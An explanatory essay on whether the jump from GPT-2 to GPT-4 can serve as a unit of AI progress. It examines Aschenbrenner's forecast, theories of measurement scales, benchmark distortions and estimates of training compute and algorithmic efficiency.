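# Is the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 a well-defined unit of AI progress?

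## What is the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump, and why is it used as a unit?

The GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump is the difference between two OpenAI language models, GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-4, released in 2023. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. GPT-2 could continue a story for a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 could pass professional exams. People who forecast AI progress often use this jump as a unit and predict that another of the same size will come by some date, which is a clear prediction only if the size of the first jump is clear.

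### The three models

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that OpenAI trained the model simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, GPT-2 could write a continuation that stayed coherent for a page or more. It usually took a few tries to get a good one, and some of the bad ones described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over the rest of the year.

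GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It used largely the same method as GPT-2 but was much larger, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) compared with 1.5 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, they made up the word "Gigamuru", told the model it was a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote that its uncle had given it a Gigamuru and that it loved to play it at home. When the prompt included worked examples, the model also solved every two-digit addition in a test of 2,000 problems, and 80% of three-digit additions.

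Fortune (2023) reported GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 and its exam results. The result people remember best is from the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version, while GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained a year earlier, scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 still made up facts and made simple reasoning errors.

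### Some terms

Developers build a model like GPT-4 in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The result is a base model, which continues text but isn't necessarily helpful. OpenAI noted that it needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". Post-training covers everything developers do to the base model afterwards. For GPT-4 this included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were base models, whereas the GPT-4 released to the public had been through post-training.

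Researchers track pretraining by the loss, which is the average error of a model's predictions on text it has not seen. For each prediction, they compute −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Lower is better: a model that was certain and right scores 0, while one that gave the right continuation a one-in-ten chance scores about 2.3, using natural logarithms. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

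Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It grows so fast that forecasters count it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Better methods also let developers reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by an estimate of how much more efficient training has become since some reference date. Suppose a company uses 100 times more compute, and new methods need only a tenth as much compute for the same result. Effective compute has then risen 1,000-fold, or by 3 OOMs, with 2 from the extra compute and 1 from the better methods.

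### Aschenbrenner's argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He sets a high standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that could fully do his own job or that of an AI researcher. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that such systems will exist by 2027, and he bases most of his argument on the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump.

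He first breaks the jump into three parts. OpenAI used far more training compute and better training methods, which he adds together as effective compute. He calls the third part "unhobbling", meaning changes that remove an obvious obstacle to a model using the abilities it already has. One example is letting a model work through a maths problem step by step, when earlier it had to answer at once. Another is the post-training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

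Next he asks how much of each the following four years should supply.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Training methods | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to an agent that works like a remote colleague |

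A gain of 5 OOMs is a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner illustrates this by saying that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of that level in a minute.

In his comparison, the first increase in effective compute and unhobbling took models from a preschooler's abilities to a clever high-school student's. He infers that a second increase of about the same size should produce "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized qualitative jump". Starting from a clever high-school student's abilities, that jump would probably lead to models that outperform people with doctorates and could do AI research themselves. He expects progress to speed up further once AI systems do AI research.

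Aschenbrenner's figures support the claim that the two jumps are equal in size less firmly than his wording suggests. His forecast of 3–6 OOMs means multiplying compute by 1,000 to 1,000,000, while the past jump of 4.5–6 OOMs multiplied it by about 30,000 to 1,000,000. If the next four years brought between 3 and 4.5 OOMs, the forecast range would be correct, but the second jump would be smaller than the lowest estimate of the first. The claim of equal size therefore depends on his best guess of 5 OOMs. That is faster than the trends he cites, which are half an OOM a year for compute and half an OOM for methods, or 4 OOMs in four years. The extra OOM has to come from unusually heavy spending, which Aschenbrenner argues for separately, citing reported plans for computing clusters costing $100 billion or more. He also describes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as "an unusual overhang", a quick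 catch-up from a small experiment to a whole data centre, so some of the original jump was a one-off.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges much of this. He calls comparing AI with human intelligence "difficult and flawed", and his own analogy "highly imperfect". He writes that "the error bars are large" on the forecast as a whole. He worries most that developers will run out of internet text to train on, and sees "a very real chance things stall out" as a result. He also says unhobbling might progress less than he hopes, leaving expert chatbots that cannot work on their own. But he allows that a new method could make progress faster than he forecasts.

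### Two senses of "jump"

In this argument, "jump" refers both to an increase in inputs (a certain number of OOMs of effective compute, plus some unhobbling) and to the change in what the models can do. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, separates the two in its summary of Aschenbrenner. It says he expects effective compute to rise by another five OOMs, and expects this rise to bring "a comparable increase in the capabilities of the AI".

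The trends in spending and methods are relevant only to the first expectation. The second also assumes that equal inputs give equal outputs wherever on the scale one starts. Aschenbrenner supports this assumption by arguing that models improve predictably with every OOM. In his notes, he says that the trend in loss has held over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute. He says that performance on practical tasks also follows trends, and that "It's usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph."

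There is good evidence that the improvement is predictable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, and these forecasts were good for most groups of problems. But OpenAI also says that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had got worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

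But predictable improvement need not come in equal steps. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute, b is negative, and c is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. Under this formula, each OOM of compute shrinks the gap between the loss and the floor by the same *proportion*. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap starts at 1 and each OOM removes a fifth of what remains. The first five OOMs bring the gap down to about 0.33, a fall of 0.67, and the next five bring it down to about 0.11, a fall of only 0.22. The two steps are equal if one compares ratios, but not if one compares differences. The formula also doesn't measure how much more a model can *do* when its loss falls by either amount, and a smaller fall late on might matter more than a large one early on.

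The change in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-4 came from compute, methods and unhobbling together, but only the first two have been quantified. Aschenbrenner accepts that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale, though he thinks its gains were of roughly similar magnitude. A second jump of equal input would need an equal amount of unhobbling. Turning a chatbot into an agent is a different sort of change from turning a base model into a chatbot, so there is no obvious way to tell whether the amounts are equal.

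Aschenbrenner's forecast arguably doesn't need the two jumps to be exactly equal. He says that counting OOMs lets one extrapolate only "roughly, qualitatively", and a second jump somewhat smaller than the first might still reach the level of an AI researcher. But the forecast then depends on how far GPT-4 was from that level and how much ability the next few OOMs add, and calling the result another jump of the same size doesn't establish either.

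### Why forecasters reach for it, and what they mean

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is appealing as a unit partly because models eventually max out benchmarks. MMLU came out in 2020 as a benchmark meant to last, and Aschenbrenner counted it as basically solved three years later. He expects the models of 2027 to have maxed out every benchmark that existed when he wrote, so he could hardly state his forecast as a score on one of them. A figure in FLOP would not help most readers either, but many had used these models or seen their output, so they could picture a jump between them. *The case for AGI by 2030* uses the jump this way. Its central question is what explains the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and whether another will follow.

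Other forecasters measure the same jump differently. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, concluded that by 2030 it will very likely be possible to train models that exceed GPT-4 in scale as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. "Scale" here means raw training compute, not counting better methods, and the jump is a factor of 10,000, or 4 OOMs. The researchers estimated what electricity, chips, data and hardware speed would permit, and left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. They treated the gain in ability separately, writing that if companies do go ahead, the world *might* see advances as drastic as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

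Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI could speed up its own development, measures progress in single generations. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if AI took over the work of improving AI software, effective compute could rise by about 13 OOMs before hitting limits, or about four "GPT-sized" jumps, each as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate explicitly assumes that the recent relationship between effective compute and capabilities continues to hold, and Aschenbrenner's argument needs the same assumption. It also treats the two generational jumps as interchangeable. Dividing 13 by 4 gives a little over 3 OOMs per generation, close to the 3 OOMs Aschenbrenner gives in one passage for GPT-3 to GPT-4.

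Two such generations come to about 6.5 OOMs, which is above the top of Aschenbrenner's range for the same pair of models. These figures are rounded and not meant to be precise, but "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump" can mean 10,000 times more compute by Epoch AI's figure, or about three million times more effective compute by Forethought's.

Forethought does not always use GPT generations as its unit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses "years worth of AI progress", where a year is a tenfold increase in effective compute, roughly how much it has recently grown each year. This unit has a fixed size by definition, but it measures only input, so readers have to work out for themselves what an AI system could do after ten such years.

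The figures for GPT-4 are also outsiders' estimates, since OpenAI's technical report gave neither the model's size nor its training compute. Researchers might still measure the jump in several ways. Training compute measures how much computation went into the models, and prediction loss measures how well they learned to predict text in pretraining. Benchmarks measure what the models can do, and some researchers have combined many benchmarks into a single scale with a wider range, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can also compare the models with people, either by the school age that the models' abilities resemble or by how long a person would need for the tasks the models can complete.

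## What would the jump have to satisfy to be a unit?

Anyone who predicts another GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump treats the gap between two models as an amount, like ten degrees or five kilometres, that could occur again from a more capable starting point. For the jump to be a unit, there must be a scale that measures how far apart models are. Compute, loss and test scores all assign numbers to models, but numbers can rank things correctly without measuring the distances between them.

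### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as how loud a sound seems. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report in 1940, mostly about what "measurement" means. To resolve this, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that scales be sorted by how much one can alter their numbers without losing the information they carry.

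An ordinal scale gives only order. One of Stevens's examples is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral gets a higher number. Three minerals numbered 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be numbered 1, 50 and 51, so the gaps between the numbers don't measure differences in hardness.

On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C are equally spaced, and they are still equally spaced when converted to 50, 68 and 86 °F. The two scales have different zeros and degree sizes, but these don't affect whether two gaps are equal. Ratios do change, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so it makes no sense to call 20 °C "twice as hot" as 10 °C.

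A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one can change only the size of its unit. Length is measured on a ratio scale, and so is temperature in kelvin, which starts from absolute zero.

| Scale | Example | A claim about AI that would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-2 |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | The next jump will be as large as the last |
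| Ratio | Temperature in kelvin | GPT-4 is ten times as capable as GPT-2 |

So the forecast of a second jump needs an interval scale, but not a true zero of ability. Stevens gives the example of calendar dates, which form an interval scale because the starting year is a convention, yet one period of time can be exactly twice as long as another. Jumps between levels of ability could be compared in the same way as periods between dates.

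He also suggests squaring all of a scale's values as a quick check. If the scale still serves its purpose, it isn't an interval scale. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a test. The squares are 400, 1,600 and 3,600, which rank the models in the same order, but the gap between the top two is now two-thirds larger than the gap between the bottom two. Someone who says the three models are equally spaced in ability needs a reason to prefer the original scores to the squares.

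### Conditions for a unit

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the official vocabulary of measurement, defines a *measurement unit* as a quantity that people adopt by convention to express any other quantity of the same kind as a multiple of it. Units can be arbitrary, as the metre was, so the arbitrary choice of GPT-2 and GPT-4 doesn't rule out the jump between them as a unit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) similarly says that people can build a scale from familiar reference points, such as freezing and boiling water, if they then define what one may do with the numbers. GPT-2 and GPT-4 could be such points if three conditions hold.

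Other people must be able to repeat the measurement of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Anyone can freeze and boil water to calibrate a thermometer, but outsiders can only estimate GPT-4's training compute. The gap also depends on whether one measures GPT-4 before or after post-training.

For the jump to be a unit, gaps in AI progress must add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that for Euclid, one line measures another if it fits into it a whole number of times. Training compute behaves like this if one counts in OOMs, since two successive hundredfold increases make 4 OOMs. Forethought's figure of four "GPT-sized" jumps requires gains in ability to add up too, and it is hard to see how anyone would check that they do. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that length has well-established rules for addition,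 while the basis for combining or even ordering the various attributes of AI "can be tenuous". Stevens requires some procedure for telling when two gaps are equal, but he would not insist on physically joining things together. Temperature has a good scale even though two cups of water at 20 °C don't make water at 40 °C.

Finally, a gap of a given size must mean the same amount at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Thermometers meet this condition to the extent that the liquid inside them expands evenly, but many hardness scales don't. The International Organization for Standardization's *Quantities and units* uses Rockwell hardness, a rating for metals, as its example of an ordinal quantity, one whose values can be ranked but not added or subtracted. Such quantities usually aren't part of the systems of equations that relate length, mass and time.

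### From a score to what people care about

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, then a contractor with Forethought, argued that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one more unit always stands for the same amount of improvement.

His argument depends on two relationships. A measurement has to track the thing it measures, as a maths test tracks skill at answering maths questions. That skill then has to track what people care about, which is being good at mathematics. Even if both relationships are imprecise, the order of the scores still generally reflects ability, so a student who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4. But she isn't 50% better, and the gap in ability between them need not equal the gap between students who get 4 and 2.

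We can put rough numbers on "probably". Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.6, everything follows a bell curve, and real ability affects the score only through the skill that the test measures. The correlation between score and ability is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the higher scorer of two randomly chosen students is the abler one about 62% of the time. If each link has a correlation of 0.9, this rises to about 80%. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are so far apart that nobody doubts their order, but a test could easily rank two models released in the same month in the wrong order.

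For sizes to carry over, both links have to be almost as strict as physical laws. Lewis finds that they sometimes are, as in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Football is more typical. A stopwatch measures a player's speed exactly, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. With ball control, even the first link is uncertain, because nobody knows whether equal steps on a ball-control test are equal steps in the skill itself.

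Chess comes closer to having a real scale. A rating system can give each player a strength such that doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent, and being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. But the best chess programs now never lose to people, which makes their odds infinite, and few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Most work that people want from AI isn't a contest, so it has no odds of winning.

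Lewis applies the argument to all the common measures of AI, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons. He allows that people can roughly compare some gaps. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger. Such a scale falls somewhere between ordinal and interval. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) examines this category. On such a scale, a forecaster could reasonably say that the next jump will be far smaller or far larger than the last. It is harder to defend saying that the two will be the same size, because that requires finer comparisons, which people can't make.

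### Benchmarks as warped projections

Lizka Vaintrob had made a related argument that February in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026). She thinks of a benchmark as a projection of some ability onto a line, like a reflection in a funhouse mirror, which stretches some parts and squeezes others. The warping comes from the choice of tasks. Most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks, scored by the fraction a model completes. If the designer happened to include many tasks of similar difficulty, that difficulty takes up a large part of the scale.

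Suppose a test has ten problems at each of difficulty levels 1 to 4, and sixty at level 5. Models that climb one level a year will score 10, 20, 30, 40 and then 100. The fifth year looks like a breakthrough only because the designer put most of the problems at level 5.

Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard maths problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means that a model has solved 60 more of them. It might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems all required. The only way to find out is to look at which problems it solved, and by then the score adds little information. Sometimes it is even unclear which of two systems is better. She describes one system that solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of an extra-hard set, and another that solves 60% and 5%.

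She is less worried about scores that directly estimate something in the world, such as how much faster people work with AI help. She includes time horizons in this group, though Lewis would not. She doubts that averaging many benchmarks would cancel out the distortions, because benchmarks have a lot in common, and twenty of them might amount to only about three independent measurements.

Vaintrob says that she has no real background in benchmarking and doesn't know how warped existing benchmarks are. This weakens her argument less than it might seem, because the argument requires only that nobody knows the shape of the warping well enough to correct for it, even if the warping is small. She prefers to show how much models have improved by putting their outputs side by side. Many people learned of the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump this way, and the comparison leaves no doubt that the jump was big.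 But it doesn't give the jump a size that could be compared with the difference between a later pair of outputs.

### Does ability come in amounts?

Calling a measure of ability distorted suggests that there is a true quantity behind it. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has spent decades questioning whether this is true of people. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he argues that psychometrics, the field that designs and analyses psychological tests, has never seriously tested the hypothesis it rests on, that abilities are quantities. An ability might instead have only an order, so that some people have more of it than others but there is no fact about how much more.

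Michell shows that some comparisons of size follow from order alone and others don't, and the same is true of gaps between models. The gap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 must be smaller than the gap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because the second gap contains the first. But forecasting "another jump" requires comparing the gap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the gap from GPT-4 to some later model. Neither of these gaps contains the other, so the order of the models doesn't determine which is larger.

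Psychologists do have a method that seems to give sizes. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together, from who answered what correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to rate AI systems. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β)),

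where θ is the person's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two units higher, about 88%. Researchers can work backwards from the answers to a number for each person, and the gaps between these numbers look meaningful.

Michell objects that the gaps come entirely from error. Without luck or distraction, each person would answer every question up to their level correctly and every harder one wrongly. The results would rank people but give no information about the distances between them. Better observations would therefore eliminate the measurement, whereas in other sciences they make it more precise. He compares this to seeing planets around a star through a haze that vanish when the haze clears. Lewis suggests a possible answer. If a person of a given ability really does have,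 say, a 73% chance of answering a question correctly, then the randomness is part of the ability, and removing it would discard information.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, had already defended IRT against an earlier version of the charge. They accept that nobody can test the quantity hypothesis on its own. But researchers regularly test it together with the other assumptions of an IRT model, and reject models that fit the data badly. Borsboom and Mellenbergh think all science tests hypotheses together in this way. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that he was criticising psychometricians, not their models. His 2008 paper adds that a good fit proves little, because test designers tend to throw out the questions that don't fit.

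He does describe evidence that would count. Researchers should compare an abler person's chance of answering a harder question with a less able person's chance of answering an easier one, since ranking the people and the questions doesn't determine which chance is higher. If abilities are quantities, many such comparisons must fit together in a particular pattern. Ideally, a theory would also explain why one question requires, say, exactly twice as much ability as another.

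Such tests might be easier with AI models than with people. Lewis points out that models don't get tired and researchers can reset them, so in principle the data could be far better. He also takes some hope from the history of temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly, but scientists reached a sound scale by improving their theories and instruments together. Measures of AI progress disagree much more than thermometers do, with progress roughly linear on some and exponential on others.

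### What two points can support

Suppose a model scores 10 in year 0, its successor scores 20 in year 4, and the target is 40. A forecaster who expects scores to rise by 10 points every four years predicts that they will reach the target in year 12. One who expects scores to double every four years predicts year 8. A third, who expects each four-year gain to be half the one before, predicts that scores will never reach the target, because they would stay below 30.

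| | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady addition | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Steady doubling | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Halving gains | 10 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 |

On the last path the score never passes 30, so it never reaches the target. All three forecasts match the two scores so far exactly. A score from year 2 would hardly help tell them apart, because the forecasts for that year are 15, about 14 and about 16. The forecasters could also all predict "another jump of the same size" without agreeing on what that means, since the first could mean another 10 points and the second another doubling.

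A commenter on Vaintrob's post gave the best reply to this kind of doubt, which is that lines that have been straight tend to stay straight. The commenter suspected that this holds even when the line is straight only because someone chose a simple transformation of the axis, and asked for a counterexample. On this view, a forecaster can use any scale on which the trend has been straight, whatever its units mean. If scores have gone 10, 20, 40, 80 at regular intervals, their logarithms rise in a straight line, and the natural forecast for the next score is 160. Aschenbrenner's search for "the right log-log graph" follows the same idea, and OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss shows that it can work well.

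This defence is enough if the forecast's target is itself a score, such as 40, but it doesn't show that two gaps are equal in ability. If someone chooses the axis to make progress look like a straight line, equal periods of time will look like equal gains, and "another jump of the same size" will mean only "another four years at the usual pace".

The reply also works only if the record is reasonably long, because many different axes will make a short record look like a straight line. Any two points lie on a straight line whatever the axis, so GPT-2 and GPT-4 alone can't justify extending the line. The evidence for that has to come from the models before, between and after them.

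### What a forecast from the jump needs

A forecaster could manage without a true unit of ability, but would still need three things:

- **A repeatable input.** Developers must be able to supply again whatever produced the first jump. They can buy more compute, but they can turn a base model into a chatbot only once.
- **A stable return.** The same input must bring about the same gain as before. A shrinking return is also fine if the forecaster knows how fast it shrinks.
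- **A known position for the target.** The forecaster must know how far GPT-4 was from, say, an AI researcher, on the same scale that gives the return.

Suppose 5 OOMs of effective compute raised models' scores by 10 points on some sound scale, and the target is 10 points above GPT-4. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, the trend Aschenbrenner cites, models reach the target in five years. If each OOM now adds half as many points, they need ten years. If the target is also 20 points above GPT-4 instead of 10, they need twenty. A mistake about the points gained per OOM or about the target therefore matters as much as a mistake about effective compute. Effective compute is much easier to check, though, and training compute is the easiest part of it to count.

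## How large is the jump in training compute?

OpenAI used roughly 2,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2, or 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. That range is fairly narrow given that OpenAI never published GPT-4's figure. Better training methods also increased what a given amount of compute could achieve, but estimates of how much they added to the jump differ by several OOMs.

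### The figures for each model

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* lists compute estimates from Epoch AI. The increases below are calculated from those estimates, and the intervals from the dates when OpenAI announced each model.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model | Time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | about 4 × 10^21 | | |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | about 3 × 10^23 | 75 times, or 1.9 OOMs | 15 months |
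| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | 27 to 133 times, or 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs | 34 months |

Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, although the low end of his table works out to 2,000. Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* table gives a central estimate for GPT-4 of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. By the central estimate, GPT-4 used 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, which had used 75 times as much as GPT-2. The two generational jumps were almost the same size, and together they come to about 3.7 orders of magnitude.

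The jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 are the same size only as ratios. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 more operations than training GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 more than GPT-3, an increase 70 times as large. Forecasters prefer ratios because models seem to improve by similar amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, but that is a finding about models, which counting operations can't confirm. Still, compute is measured on a ratio scale, so "70 times as much" means the same thing for a small model as for a large one.

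The first step also took much less time than the second. Compute grew by about 1.5 OOMs a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by 0.5 to 0.75 OOMs a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The first step was so fast largely because GPT-2 was small even for its time. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, DeepMind had already passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017 with two programs that played the board game Go, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Each used at least 25 times as much compute as GPT-2 would two years later. GPT-4 used at most about 210 times as much as either of them, or 2.3 OOMs.

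This is the "overhang" that Aschenbrenner mentions. At the long-run trend he cites of half an OOM a year, compute would have grown by only about 2 OOMs in four years. The other 1.7 or so came from the fact that GPT-2 used far less compute than developers could already afford. A company that now trains its models with as much compute as it can get has no such gap.

### How outsiders estimate compute

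When a developer publishes enough about a model, outsiders can count the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual formula for language models:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model reads in training, counted again each time it rereads them. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which makes 6. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

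The estimate of GPT-2's training compute is uncertain because it depends on how many times OpenAI went through the training text, which its announcement did not give. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, so a total of 4 × 10^21 FLOP implies about 440 billion tokens. Its 40 gigabytes of text contained only about 10 billion tokens, at a typical four characters each, so the estimate assumes more than 40 passes through the text. With half as many passes, the jump to GPT-4 would be 0.3 OOMs larger.

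The other main method is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed, and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, which is typically 30–50% in large training runs. Epoch AI's example is iGPT-L, an OpenAI image model. OpenAI reported that training it took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

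For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports, and its database lists 25,000 A100 chips. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 30–50% of that speed, the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations would have taken about 62 to 104 days. If the reports were wrong about the number of chips or the training time, the estimate is wrong in the same proportion.

Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's training compute is much narrower than its "Speculative" label for the GPT-4 entry suggests. That label normally means the true value could be 31 times higher or lower, which would put the jump anywhere from 2.2 to 5.2 OOMs, but it reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameters and training text. The compute estimate for GPT-4 may also be too high, which would make the jump smaller. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring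 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute behind his company's models have typically been too high.

Epoch AI's third method, for developers who disclose little, is to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It used this method for some later OpenAI models, but not for GPT-4. These estimates can't show how much compute improves ability, because they rely on an assumed relationship between the two. Epoch AI advises excluding them from any such analysis.

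### The efficiency multiplier

Suppose a method from 2019 needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of performance, and a method from 2023 needs 10^24. The older method needs ten times as much compute, so the efficiency multiplier is 10. Effective compute is the compute a developer actually used multiplied by this number.

The direct way to find the multiplier for this jump would be to train a model with OpenAI's 2019 methods until it was as good as GPT-4. If the multiplier is 100, that would take 100 times as much compute as GPT-4 used. Researchers have therefore mostly relied on existing models.

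A review in Epoch AI's newsletter describes two ways of doing this. One is to pick a level of ability, find the model that reached it with the least training compute each year, and measure how fast that compute fell. This can give very misleading results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

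The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates the ability of many AI models to their compute and release dates. Using this approach on language models released since 2012, Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 a gain of about threefold per year. They assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which the review calls "clearly false". If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, gains from one may be wrongly attributed to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, after correcting for this, progress could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. The review concludes that changing such assumptions could change some estimates by a factor of nearly ten.

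*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a newer estimate, of about 6 times a year. It uses a single capability score for each model, combined from many benchmarks, and assumes that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is the score, F is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in compute but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To gain that much from compute alone, ln F would have to rise by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

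The weakest part of the estimate is k, which measures how much models gain from extra compute. The estimate is 5 times a year using the first Llama family and 4 times using Llama 2. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute, with a k of 0.12, so better methods must explain more of the progress, and the estimate rises to 20 times a year. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1 to 50 times a year.

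The newsletter's reviewer guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, including gains from post-training. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times, and says his guess could easily change. He is uneasy that a tenfold yearly rate implies a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, since their designs aren't very different. He thinks much of the explanation is better training text, and some of it is that new methods help large models more than small ones.

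### Why there may be no single multiplier

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that helps large models more than small ones. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. In that case, the design's efficiency gain can only be stated for a given run size.

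Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a large effect of this kind. They trained small models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which OpenAI has used for all its GPT models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most smaller improvements since 2017, by contrast, seemed to help equally at every scale tested.

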